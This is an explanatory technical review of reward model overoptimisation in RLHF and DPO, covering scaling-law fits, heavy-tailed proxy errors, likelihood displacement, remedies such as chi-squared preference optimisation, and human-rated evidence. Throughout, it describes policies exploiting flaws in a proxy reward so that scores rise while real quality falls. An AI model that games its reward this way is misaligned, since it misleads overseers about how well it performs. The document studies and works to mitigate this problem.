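"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" interprets the two fitted coefficients, α and β, in terms of Goodhart's law. Proxy reward rises roughly linearly with d, and α is the corresponding slope for gold reward, so the difference between the slopes would measure regressional Goodhart. The paper attributes β mostly to extremal Goodhart, and it attributes the decline of β in larger reward models to their greater robustness.

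This reading fits best-of-n better than reinforcement learning, where α is the gold reward at d = 1 rather than a slope, so a change in extremal errors could alter α as well as β. The reading also implies that repeated rounds of training would reduce extremal Goodhart but not regressional Goodhart, because the predicted gain, βd log k, depends on β but not α.

### How a parabola could arise

A simple model of extremal Goodhart leads to the best-of-n formula. If proxy reward equals ad, and gold reward is a concave quadratic in proxy reward, bP − cP², then gold reward is

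abd − a²cd² = d(α − βd), with α = ab and β = a²c

This treats each policy as if all its responses had the same proxy reward. To allow for their spread, we can assume that proxy rewards are normal with standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and that a response with proxy reward P has an average gold reward of P − P²/4, which peaks at P = 2. For the KL-penalised optimum, the mean of P is √2·d and its standard deviation is still 1, so the gain in average gold reward over the reference policy is √2·d − d²/2. This matches the 2022 best-of-n formula exactly.

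For best-of-n itself the match is only approximate, because the spread of the kept responses shrinks as n grows. The last column below is a curve of the 2022 form, d(1.503 − 0.477d), chosen to pass through the values at n = 10 and n = 1,000:

| n | d | Gold gain in the model | Gold gain on the 2022 curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.14 | 1.13 |
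| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

The quadratic is an assumption of the model, but any smooth relation with a single peak looks roughly quadratic near that peak, which may be why the formula works over moderate distances. At much larger distances the parabola falls without limit, but real quality might level off, for instance if the highest-scoring answers are already useless.

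Mroueh's analysis of best-of-n supports a similar conclusion. If the proxy reward never differs from the gold reward by more than ε, the gain in gold reward is at least the gain in proxy reward minus 2ε. Gold reward can therefore fall without limit only if the proxy's errors are unbounded.

Mroueh also offers an explanation of the fall, in the form of an upper limit on the gold gain:

gold gain ≤ s√(2 KL₁) − δ · KL₂

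Here KL₁ is the KL divergence of the policy that optimises the proxy, and KL₂ is that of a policy that optimises the gold reward with the same penalty. If the two were equal, the right-hand side would be a best-of-n curve with α = √2·s and β = δ. They generally differ, and the result only limits gold reward rather than predicting its value. The result also assumes that the proxy overestimates gold reward by an amount that grows at least as fast as δ·KL₂. With independent normal noise, no single δ satisfies this condition at every penalty strength, so the fall comes from the assumption.

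The d log d term is harder to explain. Gao and colleagues did not derive it, and the bounds from Mroueh and from Aouad and colleagues don't contain such a term. The quadratic model could produce it only if PPO's proxy gain, relative to its value at the peak, were 61% at half the peak distance, 162% at twice the peak distance and 260% at four times. That is growth of roughly d to the power 0.7, whereas the measured proxy rewards eventually grew roughly in proportion to d. Extrapolating the reinforcement learning formula therefore relies only on how well it fits the data.

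### Heavy-tailed errors

The √KL ceiling fails if extreme proxy rewards are common enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed rewards, for which the chance of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at). They prove that some policies can then achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence.

The proof constructs a new policy by raising the total probability of responses with proxy rewards above t to c/t. For example, suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ under the reference policy, and c = 10. With t = 1,000, the new policy gives such responses 1% of the time, which raises the average proxy reward by about 15 at a KL of 0.15 nats. With t = 100,000, it gives them 0.01% of the time, and the average rises by the same amount at a KL of only 0.002 nats. If the proxy reward were normally distributed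 with the same standard deviation, the same gain would require about 150 nats.

The policy behaves like the reference policy nearly all the time, so its gold reward hardly changes, provided that gold reward is not itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. It would make d useless as a measure of safety, since a policy could exploit the proxy to any degree while staying very close to the starting model. However, other kinds of policy also score well, and the training dynamics determine which kind emerges.

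When errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, by contrast, gold reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided its distribution has no upper bound. Because exp((gold + error)/λ) is a product of one factor for quality and one for error, reweighting by the proxy changes the distribution of gold reward just as reweighting by the gold reward itself would. The error only adds to the KL divergence.

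Kwa and colleagues also model optimisation as keeping only the responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of gold reward but heavy-tailed, with a tail sufficiently heavier than gold reward's, the average gold reward returns to the reference policy's level as the threshold rises. Independent error cannot push the average below that level, so gold reward rises and then falls back to it. Under the 2022 formulas, gold reward instead drops below that level and keeps falling, so the two predictions would differ most at distances beyond the measured range.

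To see which case applies in practice, they used two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B, to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens each. They also used Starling to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

A search for token sequences with extreme rewards also found no sign of heavy tails. Producing the highest-reward sequence it found 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed proxy reward suggests light-tailed errors but does not prove them.

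Gold reward would not have fallen in Gao and colleagues' experiments if the reward models' errors had been light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depended on quality, but they say OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavy-tailed errors. In their example of dependence, the proxy is right on average at every level of quality. Gold reward is normally distributed with variance 1. The proxy adds noise with variance 4 to the scores of responses within one standard deviation of the mean, and it scores all others exactly.

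Keeping only responses with a proxy reward above 1 gives an average gold reward of about 0.74. Raising the threshold to 3 lowers the average to about 0.34, because most of the responses that pass are mediocre ones with lucky scores. As the threshold rises further, the average climbs slowly towards 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the better of the noisy responses still pass more often. Even so, gold reward rises and falls along the way and stays bounded, whereas independent error would have let it grow without limit.

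### The geometry of optimising a proxy

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the fall without relying on noise. They study environments with finitely many states and actions, and represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Each reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's average reward depends only on how far along that direction its point lies.

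Moving straight in the proxy's direction raises gold reward whenever the angle between the proxy and gold directions is below 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it can go no further that way. It has to move along the face instead, which may lower gold reward.

As an example with two coordinates, let the gold reward be x and the proxy reward be x + y, with the limits 2x + y ≤ 3 and x ≥ 0. From the origin, the steepest path for the proxy raises x and y equally until it reaches the boundary 2x + y = 3 at x = 1, y = 1. It then follows that boundary to x = 0, y = 3. The proxy reward rises from 0 to 2 and then to 3, while the gold reward rises from 0 to 1 and then returns to 0.

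For a language model answering a single prompt, the solid is the set of all probability distributions over responses, and the policy reaches a face when some response's probability drops to zero. Gold reward then starts to fall if the proxy and gold reward disagree about the remaining responses. Policies trained with a KL penalty never quite reach a face, so their curves would bend gradually where this example has a corner.

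Karwowski and colleagues varied the proxy's distance from the true reward in small grid worlds, random environments and decision trees. The true reward rose and then fell in only 19.3% of their experiments. They measured optimisation by the strength of a different kind of regularisation rather than by KL from a reference policy, so their curves have no α or β to compare with those from 2022.

This geometry makes extrapolation unreliable. Gold reward on the straight part of the path shows no sign of the turn ahead, so a curve fitted there would predict further gains. Karwowski and colleagues propose an early-stopping rule that provably avoids the fall, but a developer cannot get such a guarantee from the fitted curve alone.

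### Too little information about a very large world

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model agents rewarded for the outcomes they bring about. They compare the best result a policy can get without knowing anything about the environment or the designer's preferences, which is useless but harmless, with the result of a highly capable agent pursuing an arbitrary objective, which is much worse in their setting. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold v between these two baselines.

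Their main theorem gives the minimum information about the designer's preferences that a proxy must contain to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/a) × [ v log(v/w) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − w)) ]

Here w is the average true reward from the best arbitrary objective plus half its standard deviation, and a is the highest chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. For v = 0.5 and w = 0.01, the bracketed term is 2.3 bits. If a is at most one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison label carries at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons.

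The theorem assumes that each outcome's reward is independent of every other's, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about similar ones. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes that share a reward. They argue that the requirement can stay just as large if similar outcomes tend to be attainable together.

They also prove that limited optimisation can help, a result they call Goldilocks' law. However little information the designer can provide, some combination of proxy and regularisation strength beats the harmless baseline, as long as some of the equally good uninformed policies turn out better than others. Together, the two theorems allow a rise followed by a fall, but do not give the height or position of the peak, or the shape of the curve between the two extremes.

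The model applies poorly to the experiments behind the fitted curves. If we treat a chatbot's answer as the outcome, the policy can produce any answer, so a is 1 and the requirement in the example drops to 2.3 bits. The factor 1/a becomes large for agents acting in environments that their designers cannot predict. We cannot estimate this factor from overoptimisation curves measured on single answers.

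## Why direct alignment overoptimises without a separate reward model

The usual explanation of overoptimisation in PPO is that the policy writes new responses, the reward model overrates some of them, and training makes those more likely. Offline DPO doesn't have this feedback loop, because it only evaluates the responses in a fixed dataset. Its win rates still rise and then fall, much like gold reward under PPO.

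Rafailov and colleagues attribute overoptimisation to responses outside the dataset. Because the implicit reward depends on the policy's probabilities, making an unseen response more likely raises its implicit reward. The data contains no comparison that shows whether that response is good.

### What a finite set of comparisons leaves open

Put the log ratios log( π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ) of all possible prompt–response pairs into one long vector v. Each comparison i then has a "query vector" qᵢ of the same length, with +1 in the position of the preferred response, −1 in the position of the rejected one, and 0 everywhere else. The product qᵢ·v is the gap between the two log ratios, so the general loss for direct alignment is

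loss = sum over comparisons of g( λ qᵢ·v )

Stacking the query vectors gives a matrix Q with one row per comparison and one column per possible prompt–response pair. In the Pythia experiments, Q had about 92,000 rows. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single prompt has about 10²³⁵ possible 50-token responses, so Q has far more columns than rows. It therefore has a large null space, which is the set of changes to v that leave every gap, and hence the loss, unchanged.

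Rafailov and colleagues adapt a proposition from earlier work by Hejna and colleagues. The loss has infinitely many minima that place weight on responses outside the data if

1. the null space of Q contains a non-zero change that affects only responses in the comparisons, and
2. every prompt has at least one possible response that is not in the comparisons.

The proof starts from a policy that minimises the loss and applies a change of the first kind that makes some compared response less likely. The loss stays the same, but the probabilities may no longer sum to 1. Adjusting the probability of an unseen response corrects the sum without changing the loss, because no comparison involves that response.

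Their example has one prompt and three responses. y₁ is preferred to y₂ in one comparison, y₂ is preferred to y₁ in another, and y₃ is never compared with anything. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third. Under the policy (ε, ε, 1 − 2ε), the log ratios of y₁ and y₂ are both log(3ε), so the gap between them is zero and each comparison contributes log 2 to the DPO loss. The loss is therefore the same at ε = 1/3, where the policy equals the reference policy, as at ε = 0.01, where it gives y₃ 98% of the probability and its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 1 nat.

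Any dataset satisfies the first condition, because lowering the log ratios of all the compared responses to a prompt by the same amount doesn't change the gaps between them. The paper describes this condition as the harder one to satisfy and offers contradictory preferences as a way to do so. DPO needs contradictory preferences for a different reason. If nobody contradicts a preference, its loss keeps falling as the gap widens and never reaches a minimum. IPO aims for a fixed gap, so even one uncontradicted comparison gives it infinitely many minima.

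A separate reward model has the same problem. Fitting it to these two comparisons would make it score y₁ and y₂ equally but would not determine its score for y₃. If it overrated y₃ by 0.46, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with λ = 0.1 would also give y₃ 98% of the probability.

The proposition establishes which policies the loss permits, but not which one training reaches. Suppose the policy stored a separate adjustable score for each of the three responses. Starting from the reference policy, the two contradictory comparisons would cancel and the policy would not change. With only the preference for y₁ over y₂, training would raise y₁'s score, lower y₂'s and leave y₃'s unchanged, so y₃ would become less likely. In a neural network, however, all responses share the same weights, so an update for one pair changes the probabilities of other responses.

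Giving probability to unseen responses is also not a fault in itself, because almost everything a language model writes, including its best answers, is absent from the preference data. Quality falls only if the probability goes to unseen responses that are worse, and the proposition doesn't address whether that happens.

### One preference among 27 sequences

Rafailov and colleagues built a toy problem small enough to track how training changes the probability of every possible output. The policy makes three choices in a row, each among three actions, which gives a tree of 27 possible sequences. It conditions each choice on the earlier ones, as a language model does.

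They first trained a small recurrent neural network, which served as the policy, to imitate three of the sequences. They then trained it on a single preference between two of the three, using DPO, IPO or SLiC at λ = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences absent from the training data, mostly to a few of them. Under IPO and SLiC, both the preferred and the rejected sequence could lose much of their probability. One DPO run seemed to leave much of the probability on the preferred sequence, but DPO's results were noisy, and three more runs at λ = 0.1 divided the probability differently. The researchers take this as a sign that the loss has many solutions.

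The trends were similar at all three values of λ. The squared loss gave IPO no clear protection in this experiment, although IPO had been the least prone to overoptimisation in the Pythia runs. The unseen sequences had no gold reward, so the experiment shows that probability shifted to them from sequences in the training data, but not that quality fell.

### Bootstrapped token values

An appendix to the same paper gives a second explanation, which treats each token as a separate decision. Suppose each token earns a reward r, and let V be the value of an unfinished response, meaning what the policy can expect from there on. For the optimal policy under a KL penalty,

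V(now) = λ log( average, over next tokens drawn from π₀, of exp( (r + V(next))/λ ) )

The value of an unfinished response therefore depends on the values of all its possible continuations, including those that never occur in the data. In reinforcement learning, estimating one value from other estimates is called bootstrapping. It is known to cause problems in offline training, because an overestimate for an unseen action spreads to the estimates for earlier steps.

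The strength of this effect depends on λ. For example, suppose 99% of the reference policy's next tokens lead to a value of 0, and the remaining 1% are an unseen token with an estimated value of 1.

| λ | Value passed back to the previous step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 |

When λ is large, the formula is close to an average and an error on a rare token has little effect, but when λ is small, it is close to a maximum and the error passes back almost in full. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that this could also explain why a policy whose implicit reward fits the comparisons well can still write poor responses.

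The account is an interpretation of the trained policy. DPO never computes these values, and no experiment in the paper isolates their effect. The account predicts more damage at small λ, which fits the Pythia results, but any explanation in which damage grows with distance would predict the same. The toy problem shows similar trends at every λ, so it doesn't support the account.

### Equal KL, unequal exposure to error

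If the comparisons leave out most responses, the KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy near the ones they include. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the penalty is too weak to do this. Their analysis suggests that overoptimisation occurs because existing algorithms use limited data badly, rather than because limited data make it unavoidable.

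A reward model trained on responses from the reference policy is accurate on average for such responses. How accurate it is for another policy depends on a coverage coefficient,

C = average, over responses drawn from π, of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)

An average over π is an average over π₀ with each response weighted by π/π₀. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

average error under π ≤ √C × root-mean-square error under π₀

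C equals one plus a constant times the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. The chi-squared divergence penalises large probability ratios in proportion to their size, whereas KL penalises them only in proportion to their logarithm.

The reward model's error can therefore differ greatly between two policies at the same d. Suppose one policy raises the probability of a single response from one in a million under the reference policy to 10%, and otherwise behaves as before. Its KL is 1.06 nats and its C is about 10,000, so the error can grow by a factor of 100. Another policy reaches the same KL by dropping about 65% of the reference policy's responses and sampling from the rest in the old proportions. Its C is 2.9, so the error can grow by a factor of only 1.7.

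The factor of 100 can be reached. If the reward model overrates that one rare response by 1 and is right about everything else, its root-mean-square error under the reference policy is 0.001, and its average error under the first policy is 0.1.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose, χPO, changes one line of DPO. With ρ for the ratio π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), the implicit reward becomes

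λ( ρ + log ρ ) instead of λ log ρ

The new term ρ corresponds to a chi-squared penalty. The logarithm has to stay because this penalty alone can set some probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the algebra that removes the reward model. The method also clips the gap between the two implicit rewards to limit its size.

With the extra term, a large increase in a response's probability requires a much larger increase in its implicit reward. At λ = 0.1, raising the implicit reward by 1 from its starting value means multiplying the response's probability by about 22,000 under DPO, but only by about 9 under χPO. A policy that fits an inflated reward therefore moves much less probability to the response under χPO.

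Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses and n comparisons. The reference policy gives probability 1/2 to a safe response, which has a true reward of 0.5. Two rare responses have probability 1/(2n) each, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. A common bad response, also with a reward of 0, has the remaining probability. The learner knows all this except which rare response has the reward of 1.

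For n = 1,000, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the comparisons. The learner then has no data to show which one is good, and may guess wrong. The table gives the results after a wrong guess, calculated from each method's optimal policy.

| λ | d under DPO | Gold reward under DPO | Gold reward under χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
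| 0.1 | 1.08 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 0.07 | 1.96 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 2.67 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

DPO's gold reward starts at the reference policy's 0.25, then rises and falls as λ shrinks. It rises as DPO moves probability from the common bad response to the safe one, then falls as DPO moves it from the safe response to the rare bad one, which its reward wrongly rates as good. χPO uses the same wrong reward but puts only about 0.5% probability on that rare response at λ = 0.05. It can overoptimise too, but only at a much smaller λ, with its gold reward down to 0.38 at λ = 0.001.

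In this example, a developer could make DPO work by choosing λ = 0.15. Huang and colleagues therefore add a second prompt, on which a large λ hurts performance because it stops the policy from moving to the better response. With both prompts, DPO's shortfall at the best λ shrinks no faster than 1/log n, while χPO's shrinks like 1/√n.

### What the guarantee covers

The main theorem compares the policy that χPO learns with any other policy. If λ suits the comparison policy, the shortfall in true reward is, with high probability, at most of the order of

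V · e^(2R) · √( C · log(number of candidate policies) / n )

Here C is the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy, rewards range from 0 to R, and V limits the gap between implicit rewards. With enough data, χPO therefore cannot do much worse than any policy that the data cover well. This includes the reference policy it starts from, for which C = 1. Guarantees for DPO require the data to cover every candidate policy, including bad ones.

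The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the compared responses come from the reference policy, and that the network can represent the optimal policy under the new penalty. It also applies to the policy that minimises the loss, not the intermediate policies during training, so it does not predict a curve in d.

The constants are also large. With a reward range of 5, e^(2R) is about 22,000, and because n is under a square root, cancelling that factor alone would take roughly 500 million comparisons. The authors say that all earlier work has this exponential dependence, which comes from the Bradley–Terry model. The theorem gives a reason to try the method, but its bound isn't usable for a dataset the size of the Reddit summaries.

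In what they call preliminary experiments, Huang and colleagues trained a 1B Pythia model on the Reddit summaries with three seeds, and GPT-4o judged the results:

| λ | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

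χPO was far more robust at the smaller λ, but it did not eliminate overoptimisation. At λ = 0.05 its win rate dropped by about eight points between the second and fourth passes. It also stayed much closer to the reference policy than DPO at the same λ, so part of its advantage may come from moving less. Its robustness at small λ agrees with the later 3B runs by Nguyen and colleagues.

### A supervised term as a regulariser

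Another remedy adds an imitation loss to the DPO loss. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) derive it in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* by considering the worst case for each policy, which is a reward model that fits the comparisons well but scores the policy poorly relative to a baseline. They then choose the policy that does best in its own worst case, so a policy gains nothing from a high reward that the data do not support.

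This problem is hard to solve directly. If the order of the two steps can be swapped, however, the algebra behind DPO reduces it to

loss = DPO loss − ηλ × average of log π(y|x) over the baseline's responses

where η sets the strength of the new term. The researchers used the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline, which makes the new term the usual supervised fine-tuning loss. Changing λ only changes how strongly each pair pulls on the policy, whereas the supervised term also changes the direction of the pull.

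They illustrate this with one comparison, in which a beats b and nobody has judged a third response, c. DPO's loss is lowest when b has zero probability, no matter how the probability is split between a and c. An even split between a and c therefore has the same loss as always choosing a. With the supervised term, always choosing a is the only minimum.

The method has a guarantee similar to χPO's, since both need the data to cover only the policy they are compared with. But swapping the two steps requires the set of possible reward models to be convex or close to it, so that blending two reward models in the set gives another. Huang and colleagues point out that neural networks do not satisfy this condition, and prove that the supervised term can fail without it. In their example, both guesses about the rare responses lead to policies that imitate the reference policy equally well, so the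 supervised term does not favour either guess.

Liu and colleagues tested their loss on two chat models with about 7 billion parameters. The preferred responses kept a notably higher probability than under DPO. GPT-4 favoured the new models over the DPO models in 56% and 54% of comparisons, but each figure comes from 150 examples and has a standard error of about four points. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, the length-corrected win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for one model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other. These scores are for finished models, so they don't show whether the supervised term moves or removes the peak.

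### Likelihood displacement

DPO often makes preferred responses less likely, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They describe it as benign if the probability moves to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Their simplest experiments trained a model with DPO on one prompt, whose preferred and rejected responses were each one token. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

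| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | Yes, Yeah |

When the two tokens had similar meanings, the probability often went to tokens with the opposite meaning. IPO gave similar results. Models that had skipped supervised fine-tuning did too, so earlier training on the preferred responses, which is the explanation Rafailov and colleagues give, can't fully explain the fall.

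The cause is how the network represents tokens. A language model compresses the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and scores each possible next token by comparing that token's own list of numbers with the hidden state. Training on a preference pair moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list. If the two lists are similar, most of what they share cancels out, and the remaining direction may favour a third token.

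Suppose that each token had only one number, for how affirmative it is, with Yes at 2, No at −1 and Never at −2. Preferring No over Never moves the hidden state by −1 − (−2) = +1, which is towards Yes. If the model starts with 90% on No and 5% on each of the others, a single step of this size gives

| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No | 90% | 47% |
| Never | 5% | 1% |
| Yes | 5% | 52% |

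The DPO loss has improved because "No" is now about 49 times as likely as "Never", up from 18 times, but the model has switched to the opposite answer.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score. They sum the hidden states over each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. Pairs with a high score contribute most to displacement. The derivation makes the simplifying assumption that training can adjust each hidden state freely, but the score identified the harmful pairs in real datasets better than other similarity measures did.

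The effect can make a model less safe. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on a benchmark of such requests from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high similarity scores prevented the fall and worked better than adding a supervised term.

Shi, Land and Locatelli (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that a slightly lower probability for the preferred responses tends to make outputs more varied and helps the model with new situations, while a higher one goes with better recall of facts. They propose two warning signs of overoptimisation, a fall in the entropy among the k most likely next tokens and a fall in those tokens' combined probability. Developers can calculate both from the policy's own outputs, without a judge. Shi and colleagues report that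 the signs reliably indicated declining performance under several kinds of regularisation, which would make them more useful than validation loss or accuracy.

If displacement was benign at first and later became harmful, that would explain why win rates in the Pythia runs first rose while the preferred responses were losing probability. It would also explain why Pipano and colleagues (2026) avoided the later decline in win rates by limiting how much probability those responses lost. One could test this by rating the responses that gain probability before and after win rates peak.

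### Whether a shared curve implies a shared cause

PPO and DPO can overoptimise for the same reason: a separate reward model and an implicit one both learn from a finite set of comparisons and must extrapolate beyond it. In the four-response example, reinforcement learning with the same wrong reward and the same KL penalty would reach the same policies as DPO, and so produce the same curve. Better data coverage or a stronger penalty on large probability ratios should help in both cases.

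Likelihood displacement can make an unseen response more probable as a side effect of an update. For example, a model trained to prefer No over Never can learn to say Yes, without exploiting any flaw in the scoring. PPO updates can have similar side effects, but once the response becomes common, the policy will generate it, and the reward model can score it poorly and push its probability back down. Offline DPO never generates the response, so nothing corrects the side effect. This may partly explain why online training reached higher peaks than offline training in the experiments by Tang and colleagues, although their results also depended on the loss.

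We cannot distinguish between these causes from the fitted curves, because a formula with two coefficients can fit most smooth peaks over a moderate range of d. The fact that d(α − β log d) fits both PPO and DPO is therefore weak evidence that they fail for the same reason.

A more direct test would be to train a separate reward model on the same comparisons as DPO and use it to score the DPO policy's responses throughout training. If that score kept rising while gold reward fell, the policy would be making errors that the separate reward model shares, as in PPO. If both fell together, the comparisons would contain enough information to recognise the bad responses, and the problem would be how DPO learns a policy from those comparisons. The Pythia experiments don't rule out either possibility.

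## Evidence from human raters and deployed models

The gold reward came from a model for most of the curves described so far. In two studies, from 2020 and 2023, people judged the optimised policies instead, and in both their ratings rose and then fell as optimisation increased. Developers have since reported similar problems in deployed chatbots, though with fewer measurements.

### Summaries rated by people

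Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI measured the earlier of the two curves in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), two years before the scaling laws. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model on about 47,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, then used PPO to train policies against it with KL penalties of different strengths. Labellers compared the policies' summaries with those the original posters had written.

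A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually summaries with higher proxy rewards were worse. Three of the policies trained against this reward model had KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats, for λ = 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 respectively. The most heavily optimised policy reached about 250 nats, or d = 16. Its summary of a post about a broken fridge begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Most of the printed examples are complaints that somebody is "stubbornly" doing something and end with a plea for help, though the gist of the post is still recognisable.

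Stiennon and colleagues do not state in the text of their paper how many judgements they used for each point on the curve. The training data for a later reward model include 981, 215 and 208 comparisons of the three milder policies with the reference summaries. If the curve used similar numbers, its standard errors would be between 1.6 and 3.5 percentage points. Errors of that size would make the position of the peak uncertain, but would not cast doubt on the collapse at the far end. Stiennon and colleagues did not fit a formula to the curve. They varied the penalty coefficient λ, so the curve shows the effect of a weaker penalty rather than of longer training.

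They also had people rate best-of-n summaries, up to n = 2,048 (6.6 nats), to compare their reward models with ROUGE, an automatic score based on the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner under ROUGE, and at a much lower level. The paper mentions, without plotting it, that labellers found PPO and best-of-n policies about equally good when their average proxy reward was the same, although the PPO policies had moved further in KL. Gao and colleagues later found much the same with a gold model, so the similarity between the two methods at equal proxy reward doesn't seem to depend on using a synthetic gold reward.

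Human ratings also become noisier as policies improve. Labellers agreed with each other 71% of the time when comparing two summaries from the 6.7B supervised model, but only 60% of the time (with a standard error of about 6 points) when both summaries came from the 6.7B policy trained on human feedback. Comparisons with a fixed reference summary may be easier, but a human-rated curve could still need more labels near its peak than at its start.

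### Three sources of preferences in AlpacaFarm

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared human and simulated preferences on general instructions. They fine-tuned a 7B LLaMA model and collected preferences between its answers to 10,000 instructions. They judged each optimised policy by comparing its answers to 805 other instructions with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model. With 805 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points.

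The whole procedure was run with three sources of preferences. The variability in the table measures how often one annotation differs from the majority of three others.

| Source of preferences | Variability | Rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| At most 16 crowdworkers | 0.35 | Yes |
| 13 simulated annotators, with 25% of training labels flipped | 0.43 in training, 0.26 in evaluation | Yes |
| A single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No |

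The PPO runs lasted 390 steps, and performance peaked after 40 to 80 steps with both human and simulated preferences. Best-of-n performed best at about n = 16, which corresponds to a KL of 1.8 nats. Dubois and colleagues plotted win rate against proxy reward instead of KL, so the plot does not show the value of d at which PPO peaked.

The size of the fall under best-of-n is unclear. One table gives a human win rate of 50.7% for n = 1,024, and another gives 51% for n = 16. If both are right, people saw almost no difference between n = 16, the supposed peak, and n = 1,024. Alternatively, the two figures may be the same result with different labels.

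Dubois and colleagues suspected that variable labels were part of the cause, because they make the reward model worse. They tested this under best-of-n with simulated annotators. Without flipped labels, the win rate kept rising for both the single prompt and the pool of 13. They chose a flipping rate of 25% because it was the lowest of those they tried (0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%) that produced a fall, so the simulated curves resemble the human ones partly by design. The crowdworkers' labels were also more variable than those of the pool without flips, which produced no fall, but less variable than those of the pool with flips, which did. So the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary human disagreement is enough to cause overoptimisation.

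A simulated gold reward can also have the right shape and still misjudge a policy:

| Policy | Win rate by simulated annotators | Win rate by people |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.7% | 44% |
| PPO on the simulated pool's labels | 46.8% | 43% |
| PPO on the single GPT-4 prompt's labels | – | 50% |
| PPO on human labels | – | 55% |

A developer who relied on the simulated annotators would have seen a ten-point gain that human raters did not find. The simulation was much better at ranking methods. When the researchers retrained the methods on human labels, the methods ranked in almost the same order by win rate as in simulation, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (0.94 without the models the researchers had not trained).

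DPO and PPO both scored 46.8% in simulation, but Dubois and colleagues did not evaluate DPO with human raters. The human-rated curves in these two studies therefore cover best-of-n, PPO and expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on its own best-of-n answers. They don't cover DPO or any other direct alignment algorithm.

### When the raters are wrong

Coste and colleagues explain that a gold model is usually much larger than the proxy because human preferences are too complex for a reward model of limited size to capture. The extra size does not narrow the gap between raters' labels and what people want, which was the main limitation Gao and colleagues acknowledged.

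Using people as the gold standard doesn't close that gap by itself. The total error of a proxy has two parts:

what people want − proxy = (what people want − raters' verdict) + (raters' verdict − proxy)

Human ratings can miss overoptimisation when similar raters label the training pairs and judge the results. A bias they share raises both the proxy reward and the human ratings used as the gold reward, so the gold curve keeps rising while the answers get worse.

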